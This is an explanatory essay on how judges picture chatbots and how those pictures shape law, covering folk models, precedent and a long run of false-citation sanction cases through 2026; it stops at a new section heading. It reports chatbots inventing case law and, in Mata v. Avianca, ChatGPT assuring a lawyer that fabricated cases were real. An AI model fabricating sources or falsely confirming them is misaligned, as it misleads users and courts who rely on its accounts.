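# How judges picture chatbots, and the law those pictures are making

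## How a judge's picture of a machine becomes law

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is the best known, and Anthropic's Claude is another. By the spring of 2023 American judges were already dealing with lawyers who had used one, and since then courts in the United States, Britain and Canada have dealt with chatbots in disputes over professional discipline, evidence, liability, privacy and the confidentiality of legal advice. The judge is usually deciding a question that isn't about artificial intelligence itself, such as whether to fine a lawyer or whether one side must hand its records to the other, but has to say what kind of thing a chatbot is in order to answer it.

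Legislatures have mostly not defined what a chatbot is, so judges compare it to things already familiar in law. They have likened it to a search engine, a tool, a person in a conversation and, more recently, an agent. Often the comparison takes up a single sentence and the judge does not defend it, but it can still matter a good deal. If a judge treats the chatbot as a person rather than a tool, a user who typed a secret into it has told somebody, and may have lost the right to keep that secret out of court.

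### Folk models

A folk model is an everyday picture of how something works, which people use to reason about it without technical knowledge and usually without stating it. In the classic example, *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents about heating their homes and found two such models of the thermostat, which Kempton called "folk theories". In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, so turning it further makes more heat come out per minute. The feedback theory matches how the device works. The furnace runs at one speed, so setting the dial above the desired temperature does not heat the air any faster.

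One informant, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the dial to a gas pedal. He said he might turn it up high to warm a cold house quickly, though he had a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that this was sinful. Of the twelve people interviewed in detail, two described the full valve theory and at least three more described part of it. Kempton roughly estimated, from a few small samples, that 25 to 50 percent of Americans hold some of the theory.

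The wrong theory can still lead people to the right conclusion. People who hold it believe, correctly, that a lower setting at night saves fuel, but they are mistaken about why. The saving comes from a cooler house losing less heat through its walls. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, wrongly concluded that reheating the house in the morning would use up the saving. A person can therefore rely on a wrong theory for years, in the situations where they acquired it, without noticing a problem. The theory is also hard to correct. During the interview, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain his parents' furnace, but seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to adjusting the dial as before.

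Judges presumably have folk models of chatbots, as other people do, and the thermostat example shows why those models need to be tested carefully. Suppose a judge mistakes a chatbot for a search engine and penalises a lawyer who failed to check its output. The result is sensible, because lawyers should check search results too, but it is no evidence that the judge's picture is right. The error will show only when a case depends on a feature of the machine that the picture leaves out.

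### Reasoning by comparison

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges build much of the law out of earlier decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two ways they do this. A court follows a precedent because the earlier case is the same in every respect that matters, and it must follow a higher court's precedent unless it finds a relevant difference. A court can also reason by analogy from a case that is only similar, but an analogy is never binding and is weighed with other considerations.

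Similarity also depends on the legal issue. The encyclopedia's example is a knife, which is like a gun if the question is about weapons and like a teaspoon if the question is about cutlery. Similarly, a judge could reasonably compare a chatbot to a search engine when deciding whether a lawyer should have checked a citation, but reject the comparison when deciding whether a company is the author of a defamatory sentence. The danger is that one judge will find a comparison apt for one issue and another judge will apply it to a different issue.

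Lawyers have fought over such comparisons for decades. *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (Calo, 2017) describes a dispute over how the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches in the US, applies to email. The Justice Department argued that an email is like a postcard, which anyone handling it can read, rather than a sealed letter. Some courts accepted this at face value and gave email less protection. Lawyers then disagreed about files that people keep on a company's servers. One side argued that the owner had shown the files to a third party and could no longer expect privacy, while the other compared storing them there to putting them in a safe deposit box. The same dispute now arises over what users type into chatbots.

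### How a ruling spreads when it binds nobody

*Federal Law, Federal Courts, and Binding and Persuasive Authority* (Schafer, 2013) describes the American federal courts as ninety-four judicial districts, where trials take place, under twelve regional courts of appeals, with the Supreme Court at the top. A court of appeals binds the trial courts in its territory, but a trial court (in the federal system, a district court) binds no other court. A district judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a later case, according to a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), quoted in a California ruling excerpted by the legal research company Alexi. Magistrate judges rank below district judges. They assist the district judges and handle many of the disputes over discovery, the stage at which each side can demand relevant material from the other. Schafer notes that their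 decisions do not bind district or appellate courts. Several of the rulings on chatbots come from magistrate judges.

Such rulings have persuasive authority, meaning that another court may follow them but need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that how much they ought to persuade depends on who decided the case, who argued it, and what evidence and time the court had. By that standard, even a good judge's ruling on a procedural motion deserves modest weight on what a chatbot is when neither side called anyone who could explain the software.

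In practice such a ruling may get more weight than that. When a question is new there is no appellate decision, so the first trial judge's opinion is the only authority anyone can cite. A second judge has to write much less to agree with it than to disagree. Judges of the same court also avoid contradicting each other as a courtesy, known as comity. In 2010 a federal court in Ohio even said it was bound by its own earlier judgments. The Volokh Conspiracy's *District Court Opinions Precedential Within the Same District?* (2010) pointed out that the 1927 case the court cited described this only as comity, and the 1927 court had in the end declined to follow the rule.

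Fairness, as well as convenience, is a reason to follow earlier decisions. If the law allows two answers and one litigant has received the first, the next litigant in the same position has a claim to the same treatment. Equality does not require a court to repeat an error, however, so it matters a good deal whether an early comparison was a permissible choice or a mistake. Treating a chatbot as a tool for the purposes of some rule may be a permissible choice, but believing that it looks up its answers in a database is an error of fact.

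Lawyers also distinguish a court's holding, the proposition of law it needed to reach its result, from dicta, the remarks it did not need, and only holdings bind. Schafer illustrates this with a 1974 defamation case in which the Supreme Court wrote that under the First Amendment "there is no such thing as a false idea". The case concerned false facts, so the sentence was a dictum, and in 1990 the Court refused to read it as protecting everything a speaker might label opinion. The distinction matters much less among trial courts. One trial judge's opinion does not bind another, so a judge looking for help can borrow a passing remark as easily as a holding.

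Courts that borrow a ruling can also broaden it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. Readers can take that decision to be about beverages, things people consume, or any article that can injure if its maker is careless. Similarly, they can take a ruling on one person's free ChatGPT account to be about free accounts, chatbots, or AI software in general.

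### What a chatbot does

A chatbot uses a large language model, which developers train on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question and the conversation so far, the model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text (a word or part of one). The software picks a piece, adds it to the end, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Further training makes the continuations useful as answers. This basic procedure doesn't include looking anything up, so the model produces the name of a court case the same way it produces any other text. If the case appears often in the training text, the citation will probably be right. Otherwise, the model may produce something that only looks like a citation.

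The picking usually involves some chance, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The companies that run the chatbots also replace their models every few months, so someone who repeats a question a year later is very likely asking a different model.

Many chatbots can now also search the web. The program sends a query, retrieves pages and adds their text to the material from which the model generates its answer. The links then generally lead to real pages, but the model still generates the answer and can misreport the page it cites. Whether search was switched on is a factual question that affects nearly everything a judge might infer about reliability.

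The model normally runs on the provider's computers, so the provider receives whatever the user types. The provider usually stores the conversation so that the user can return to it, and may let staff review some of it, for instance to detect abuse. Some terms, mainly those for consumer accounts, also let the provider train later models on conversations, often unless the user opts out; business contracts commonly rule this out. A court can order the provider to produce stored conversations, which remain readable. Training, by contrast, adjusts the numbers inside a model, which can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text but is not an archive of it. If a user runs a model on their own machine, no provider holds the conversation.

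An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its output. The model generates a command, such as to open a file or click a button on a website. The software executes the command and returns the result, and the model then generates the next command. One instruction from a user can set off dozens of steps that the user doesn't individually see or approve.

### Four pictures

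Each of the four comparisons creates expectations about whether to trust the output, whom to blame for it, and whether what the user typed is still secret. In the table, "agent" has its legal sense of someone with authority to act for another, the principal.

| Picture | Reliability | Responsibility | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | The results exist somewhere; the pages may be wrong | The authors of the pages, and the user who relies on them | A company holds a record of the queries |
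| Tool | Steady, unless it is defective or the user is careless | The user, or the maker of a defective product | The user has told nobody |
| Interlocutor (a participant in a conversation) | As good as the speaker's knowledge and honesty | The speaker, or whoever employs the speaker | The user has told someone, and secrecy depends on who that is |
| Agent | As good as the agent's judgment and instructions | The principal, for acts within the agent's authority | The agent can hold the principal's secrets |

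The search engine comparison fits best when web search is on and the user opens the links. With search off, there may be no page behind the answer, so the user can't see where a statement came from. The comparison also affects liability, where a great deal of money is at stake. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, an Institute for Law & AI review of 55 analogies for AI and their policy implications, gives the example of Section 230, a 1996 American statute that protects online services from liability for material their users supply. If a chatbot counts as a kind of search engine, its provider might claim some of that protection. But if its output is too new and creative for that, the provider may count as an "information content provider" and be liable for what the chatbot produces.

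The tool comparison works best for responsibility, because a chatbot has no assets or legal duties and a person chose to use it. It works less well for reliability. Most tools do the same thing each time, so users can learn their faults, but a chatbot can answer fifty questions correctly and then get the next one wrong in the same fluent prose. On confidentiality, calling a chatbot a tool makes it easy to forget that the provider keeps a copy of the conversation. But online word processors and email services also keep copies on company servers, and few people would say that a lawyer who drafts a letter there has confided in the company. Anyone who wants to treat chatbots differently needs some further fact, such as that the provider trains on the conversations or that its terms allow staff to read them.

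Treating a chatbot as an interlocutor fits how people use it, because they ask, object, explain their circumstances and ask again. But unlike a chatbot, a human adviser has duties, can testify and can explain an earlier opinion. A chatbot asked "why did you write that?" generates new text, which may not correspond to what produced the first answer. The only party a user could be telling a secret to is the provider, and whether the provider has learned it depends on storage, access and terms of service, not on the product's conversational form.

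Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, warned against this picture well before ChatGPT. According to Calo's summary of their essay *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, they wanted courts to characterise robots as programmable tools, and they used the term "Android Fallacy" for the idea that a robot deserves different treatment merely because it resembles a person. Herbert Burkert, in a review for the online law journal Jotwell, described the practical worry: the more human a machine looks, the more readily people credit it with free will and the less they demand of its designers. This is a good warning about responsibility, but it would go too far as a rule about language, because a judge who writes that a chatbot "said" something has not necessarily misunderstood it. One of Kempton's informants, a farmer, called the heating system "she" and still understood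 how it worked, while Bill thought of it in mechanical terms, as a gas pedal, and was wrong.

The agent comparison suits systems that take actions, but hardly suits a chatbot that only returns text. It gives a court an established way to hold someone responsible, because the principal answers for what the agent does with authority. But agency law developed around people who agree to act for another, owe loyalty, and can themselves be liable for exceeding their instructions, none of which is true of software. The comparison is hardest to apply when a system does something nobody authorised or foresaw. Calo imagined a car, programmed to experiment with energy efficiency, that starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery and kills its owner with the fumes. Negligence law generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that happened, and a court might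 struggle to find that here. The same problem arises if the court treats the machine as a tool.

### Decisive and passing comparisons

Calo's work is also the best evidence of what judges thought about machines before chatbots. For *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo searched the headnotes of American cases (the short summaries that legal publishers attach) for the word "robot" and kept the cases that involved no actual robot. Judges consistently used the word to mean a person without a will. In *Frye v. Baskin* (1950), a girl who could not drive took the wheel of a Jeep at a boy's request, followed his directions, and crashed when he changed his mind about a turn. The court upheld a verdict in her favour because she had steered like a robot and any negligence was the boy's. In *Robots in American Law* (2016), Calo covered half a century of cases, including ones about real robots, and concluded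 that jurists on the whole have a poor and increasingly outdated understanding of robots.

That conclusion needs some care, because a figure of speech is weak evidence of what a judge believes about engineering, and Calo hedges the point. Calo also concedes that most of the robots that had come before the courts were the preprogrammed machines judges took them for, so the old picture, like the valve theory, had worked for the cases courts had heard.

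Calo's *What the Past of Robotics Law Says About Its Future* draws a distinction that is more useful for the chatbot rulings, between cases in which the robot was incidental and cases in which it mattered to the legal question. Many of the old cases were of the first kind. When a robotic lawnmower injured a cameraman on a film set, the legal issue would have been basically the same had a stage light fallen on him. In a case of the second kind, a Maryland court had to decide whether the singing mechanical animals at Chuck E. Cheese, a chain of children's restaurants, gave a "performance", which would have meant a tax on the food. The court held that they did not, reasoning that a preprogrammed robot has no skill and leaves no room for spontaneous error, and it compared them to a wind-up toy.

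The same test applies to comparisons. A comparison is decisive if the court would have reached a different result without it, given the same facts and other reasons. Otherwise, it is a passing comparison. For example, a judge might call ChatGPT a search engine in passing, then fine a lawyer under a rule that requires lawyers to read the cases they cite. The comparison is decisive when a judge orders a party to hand over its chats and the only reason given is that typing to a chatbot is like talking to a stranger.

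This resembles the test for a holding and shares one of its problems. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) notes that most jurisdictions count a statement of law as a holding only if it was necessary to the outcome, and that the meaning of "necessary" is highly contestable. Lord Simonds gave the classic objection in the House of Lords in *Jacobs v London County Council* (1950). When a judge gives two reasons and either would have been enough, the outcome survives the removal of each, so under this test a case that plainly decided two things would have decided nothing. The objection is hard to answer as an argument about what binds later courts. It is less serious for a test of what a comparison contributed to a result, but it means that calling a comparison "passing" says only that the result had other support. The judge may still have found the comparison the more convincing reason,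 and a later judge who has none of that other support can quote the comparison and make it decisive.

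## From 2023: false citations and the belief that ChatGPT is a search engine

Most court rulings on chatbots concern false citations, which are references in court papers to cases or quotations that do not exist. The lawyers in these disputes often had some idea of what a chatbot is, often a mistaken one, but the judges mostly did not need one to reach a ruling.

### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on injuries during international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the time limit for suing. He had about thirty years' experience, all of it in state courts. His firm's research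 subscription gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the trial judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), later reviewed the chat history. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy extended the time limit, and got general statements with no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases, and the program generated summaries of decisions that did not exist. A search of a database with no such cases would have returned nothing, but a language model can still continue the request with a plausible list.

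Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief, which they filed on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had looked it over for style but read none of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. Castel couldn't either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and it had invented six of the decisions. One of these, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by a different man whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight, and another cites itself as precedent.

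At a hearing in June, Schwartz testified that he had falsely assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". That belief explains much of what he did. He could not find the full text of Varghese, but someone who thinks a program retrieves documents will assume that a missing document exists and is just hard to access. "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," he recalled thinking; perhaps it was unpublished. He maintained that even when Castel threatened sanctions in May, he thought something must be wrong with the program's "search aspects". Castel did not believe that Schwartz had gone that long without realizing the citations were false.

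Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and whether the others were fake. He got replies that the cases were real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. People don't usually ask a search engine to vouch for its results, so by this point he was treating the program as a witness he could question about its earlier statements. This picture misled him too, because the answer about Varghese was only more generated text.

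In his first affidavit, Schwartz presented these ChatGPT answers as assurance that the cases were reliable. In a later one he wrote that he had asked only after the judge's order in May, when he already suspected the cases were invented. Castel treated the change in his story as evidence of bad faith. On June 22 he imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted in the spring that the cases were fake.

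### Why the judge needed no theory of the machine

Castel applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who files a paper in a federal trial court, lawyer or not, certifies that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a respectable argument for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". An invented opinion is not existing law, and a lawyer who has read none of the cases has not made a reasonable inquiry. Neither point depends on how the opinion came to be invented, so the result would have been the same if Schwartz had got his cases from a dishonest clerk.

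Castel's own descriptions of ChatGPT are also loose. He opens by saying that good lawyers get help from junior colleagues, law students, encyclopedias and databases, then adds that there is nothing improper about using a reliable AI "tool". Later he writes that the chatbot, when asked for cases, "complied by making them up", which is how one would talk about a person. These are passing comparisons, since the penalty would stand without them.

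The lawyers' picture of ChatGPT mattered because sanctions can depend on a lawyer's state of mind. When the opposing side requests Rule 11 sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the filing, and the court then asks whether it was objectively unreasonable. When the judge raises sanctions unprompted, as Castel did, the federal appeals court covering New York requires subjective bad faith, meaning that the lawyer knew something was false or deliberately avoided finding out. An honest belief that ChatGPT is a search engine can therefore be a defence. Castel accepted that poor research alone would have been unreasonable but not in bad faith. He based his finding against Schwartz on the fact that Schwartz had looked for Varghese, failed to find it, and kept quiet. LoDuca couldn't plead a mistaken belief about ChatGPT because he had made no inquiry at all.

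The defence worked in *United States v. Cohen* nine months later. Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, wanted an early end to his court supervision after prison. He sent his own lawyer, David Schwartz, three false citations he had got from the chatbot Google Bard (now Gemini). Schwartz put them in the motion, thinking they came from another of Cohen's lawyers. The opinion from the Southern District of New York (2024) quotes Cohen as saying he had understood Bard to be "a super-charged search engine" and had not realised it could produce citations that only looked real. Law360's *Michael Cohen, Atty Avoid Sanctions For AI-Generated Cites* (2024) reports that the judge found the citations "embarrassing and certainly negligent" but not the product of bad faith, and sanctioned neither man.

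So Steven Schwartz and Cohen had nearly the same wrong picture, but it protected only Cohen, who had not kept relying on it after seeing evidence that it was wrong. In February 2026, Elrod (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so".

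### Certificates, and an oath

On May 30, 2023, before Castel had ruled, a federal trial judge in Texas, Brantley Starr, issued a standing order, a set of instructions that a judge applies to every case in his courtroom. Everyone appearing before Starr had to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing, or that a human had checked the AI's language against printed law reports or a traditional database. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, an article in *Judicature*, a journal for judges, identifies this as the first standing order on generative AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reprints the order.

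Starr justified this by comparing the software to a lawyer. In a passage that Legal Dive quotes, he wrote that lawyers swear an oath to set aside their biases and to serve the law and their clients, but the programmers who made the AI systems swore no such oath. He concluded that the systems "hold no allegiance to any client".

Lack of allegiance to the client is an odd reason for the rule, since a printed law report has no allegiance either, and Starr's order treats it as the standard for checking. The passage makes more sense if we picture the chatbot as a kind of substitute lawyer without a conscience. It also gets the cause of the errors wrong, since no programmer decided that ChatGPT should invent the Varghese case, and an oath would not have prevented it. But the certificate doesn't depend on this reasoning. Its useful part is the check against a database, which would work equally well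 on false citations from a lawyer who had sworn an oath.

Other judges wrote their own versions, some of them stricter. According to Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist*, José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, began requiring litigants in May 2025 to identify the AI-generated parts of their documents and name the tools. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate in all of its appeals and asked for public comment. Elrod recounts that the court received thirteen comments, many of them from people who argued that existing rules already required accuracy, and that it dropped the idea. Those commenters were right about the law, but a certificate also warns people who may never have heard of Rule 11, and many of those who file false citations are not lawyers.

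### From fines to suspensions

The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Castel's court, took up the problem in *Park v. Kim* in January 2024. A lawyer had cited a case that ChatGPT supplied and that she had never read. The judges wrote that a lawyer needs no special rule about AI to know that her filings must be accurate. Later courts have mostly agreed, and the cases differ more in how the false text got into the filings.

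In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), the false citations came from an expert witness, Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. He had made a sworn declaration defending a Minnesota law on political deepfakes. He explained that he had left himself notes to add references, and that the model GPT-4o had apparently filled them in. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent, but suggested that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), one law firm used AI tools, including two sold for legal research, to make an outline. It sent the outline to a second firm, which put the material in a brief without knowing where it came from. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to manage part of the case, found that about nine of the 27 citations were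 wrong. He admitted that the brief had half persuaded him until he looked up the cases.

The lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal, had a different mistaken picture of ChatGPT. He wrote the brief himself, then used ChatGPT to improve the prose, as if it were an editor that would leave the substance alone. Twenty-one of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), lawyers defending Alabama's former prisons chief had filed false citations from ChatGPT. Judge Anna Manasco concluded from the many earlier cases like it that fines were not deterring lawyers.

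England has no Rule 11, but its lawyers owe duties to the court, and judges can refer them to their regulators or begin contempt proceedings. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a barrister acting for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using a chatbot but said she might have relied on AI summaries in web search results. The judges rejected her account. Dame Victoria Sharp wrote that lawyers who rely on AI have the same responsibility as lawyers who rely on a trainee's work or on an internet search. She compares AI to both a person and a search engine, which is fine here because the duty to check is the same for both.

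American appeals courts issued several rulings in 2026 on briefs with AI errors. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reported that Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer pursuing her own discrimination claims against Frontier Airlines, admitted drafting a brief with AI. In *Fletcher*, the court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerned a lawyer who filed a brief with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI product sold with Westlaw, and he had worked on its draft for six hours. The brief cited real cases, but it included three false quotations and claimed that the court had reversed a ruling it had upheld. The judges warned lawyers not to be less careful just because a trusted legal publisher sells the tool.

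The fullest explanation is in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). Two immigration lawyers had left their briefs to law graduates who were not yet licensed, and no licensed lawyer read the cases. When the court found that "Eduardo v. Garland" did not exist, the lawyers called it a typographical error for *Udo v. Garland*, a real case with a different number that did not support most of the points for which they had cited "Eduardo". The court held that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not during research and drafting, so it generally does not matter whether an error came from software or from the lawyer's own "natural intelligence". The one exception is the duty of candour, which requires a lawyer who discovers a false citation to tell the court how it got there, including whether it came from AI.

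Two other courts acted without deciding whether AI was involved. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court in *Whiting v. City of Athens* made no express finding of AI use. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the lawyer told the Nebraska Supreme Court that she had used no generative AI for the passage in question. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court did not determine where her two fictitious cases came from. Trial judges also became harsher. One example, described in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute in which both sides filed invented citations.

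| Case | Sanction | How the court described the machine |
|---|---|---|
| *Park v. Kim*, Second Circuit, January 2024 | Referral to the court's grievance panel | A generative AI tool |
| *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota, January 2025 | Expert's declaration excluded | Useful for research, but a temptation to stop thinking |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California, May 2025 | About $31,000 against two firms; briefs struck out | A technology to which no competent lawyer should outsource research and writing |
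| *Ayinde v Haringey*, High Court, June 2025 | Referral to regulators | A tool that, in its free versions, cannot do reliable legal research |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July 2025 | Public reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the state bar | A well-known source of false citations |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California, September 2025 | $10,000 | Technology, in a list with "computers" and "robots" |
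| *Amarsingh v. Frontier*, Tenth Circuit, February 2026 | $1,000 and referral to Maryland authorities | A generative AI tool |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | On Elrod's account, a program that fabricates because of its training and structure |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Sixth Circuit, March 2026 | $15,000 each, the opponents' legal fees and double costs | No finding that there was one |
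| *United States v. Farris*, Sixth Circuit, April 2026 | Removal from the case without pay; referral for discipline | A new technology whose work a lawyer must supervise |
| *LNU v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court | A tool that makes a first-semester law student's mistakes |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi, June 2026 | All four lawyers removed; two barred from the district for two years | Technology on which the lawyers relied "blindly" |
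| *State v. Smith*, Nebraska, December 2026 | Citations and arguments struck out; referral for discipline | No finding that there was one |

The severity of the sanction has more to do with how many citations were false and how the lawyer behaved once someone noticed than with the description of the chatbot. Both Elrod and the Ninth Circuit wrote that the lawyers might well have received lighter sanctions if they had been more candid.

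### Counting the cases

Courts and journalists usually take their figures on false citations from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher who teaches in Paris. He started it in the spring of 2025, and MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases that July. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and he covers the United States best because court records are easier to get there.

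Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some in which AI use was only alleged, which Charlotin calls a judgment call. An entry may record a warning rather than a penalty. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data and so has an interest in the subject, analysed the October 2026 version. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by October. Of the 587 entries, 466 do not identify the tool, so the database is weak evidence of which products are responsible.

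It also gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, or how many false citations go unnoticed. Other counts use different criteria. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached a hundred suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a search of published judgments by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales that year. Newsroom America reported that another tracker, run by the firm Axis Intelligence, had listed *State v. Smith* as an AI incident even though the lawyer denied it and there had been no finding.

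The numbers may now be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and he thinks the total is small, all things considered. In February Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better", which fitted the figures she had then. Charlotin's explanation is plausible, but later discoveries may add to the recent quarters, and some errors may have become harder to spot. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the sentence it follows.

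### False citations in judges' own orders

In July 2025 two federal trial judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix, and his opinion contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education, and his order named people unconnected to the case. Wingate at first attributed the problems to clerical error. Senator Chuck Grassley then asked both judges whether they had used AI, and released their answers in October.

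Neals replied that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against chambers policy. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI service built around web search, as a drafting assistant. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Unlike some judges who have openly consulted chatbots, neither had set out to use one.

The lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* offered much the same explanations, that a subordinate had used the software and that the person who signed did not know. The Ninth Circuit held that this was no excuse for a lawyer. Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, whose errors other judges correct on appeal, so some difference in treatment is reasonable. But the next court may quote an opinion's false citation as law, whereas an opponent and a judge both have reason to check one in a brief.

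A Georgia trial judge signed an order in the divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* that relied on two cases that did not exist. The winning side's lawyer often drafts such orders in Georgia, and the Georgia Court of Appeals inferred that the husband's lawyer had drafted this one. It set the order aside in June 2025 and fined her $2,500 after finding more false citations in her appeal brief. The trial judge gave no public explanation.

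### Can a lawyer check everything?

A duty to check is easy enough to apply to a brief with thirty citations. But AI systems can now work for hours, searching the web and opening hundreds of documents before they return a finished draft, and no lawyer could retrace all of that work.

Under the Ninth Circuit's framing of the duty, a lawyer doesn't have to retrace an agent's research. The duty applies to the paper the lawyer signs, so it grows with the paper's length, not the number of research steps. If an agent reads four hundred decisions and cites thirty, the lawyer has to read the thirty. Software can do the first part of the job, confirming that each case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project.

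Web search makes fabrications rarer, but it leaves what the Ninth Circuit calls inaccuracies, where the source is real but the account of it is wrong. The court cited 2024 tests in which AI research tools from Westlaw and Lexis hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions, counting both kinds of error. It acknowledged that the rates may have fallen since, and newer models are much better. Lawyers can still catch inaccuracies by reading the cited cases, though it gets harder to read attentively as errors get rarer.

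Omissions are harder to catch. A lawyer who reads every case cited in a brief will not discover an unfavourable case that the agent found and left out, yet American ethics rules require lawyers to disclose binding authority directly against them. A lawyer who searches a database sees the list of results and chooses among them, but an agent usually makes those choices out of the lawyer's sight. Checking citations also does not reveal false claims that something never happened. The brief in *Fletcher* contained a false statement that the other side had never served a formal Rule 11 motion, and the lawyer would have had to go through the file herself to find the error.

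It is also unclear whether better tools should reduce the duty to check. Rule 11 requires only an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, and a 2024 American Bar Association ethics opinion, quoted by Vaquill AI, makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. By those standards, a sufficiently reliable system would need less checking. Under *Noland*, which the Ninth Circuit quotes with approval, a filing should contain no citation that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified", however reliable the tool. This stricter rule is sensible for cited cases, which a lawyer has to read anyway to judge the argument, but it would be unworkable if it covered everything an AI agent read during its research.

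Search engines now put generated answers above their results, so the search engine comparison has become partly true, though not in a way that helps lawyers. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an invented case to the High Court, and understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search. Unlike Steven Schwartz, who had mistaken a chatbot for a search engine, she was using a real search engine, according to the *Guardian*'s account. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a post on an Irish blog, quotes the report, in which two judges call her explanation "unsatisfactory".

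The duty to check also depends on a person signing, as happens with court papers. When an AI agent sends an email or places an order by itself, there may be no such step, and Rule 11 does not create one.

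## 2024 and 2025: judges who put questions to chatbots

The judges in the sanctions cases rarely had to say what a chatbot is. In 2024 a few judges began asking chatbots questions and including the answers in their opinions. They had to explain why the answers deserved attention, so they wrote more openly than other judges about how they think chatbots work.

### Is a trampoline "landscaping"?

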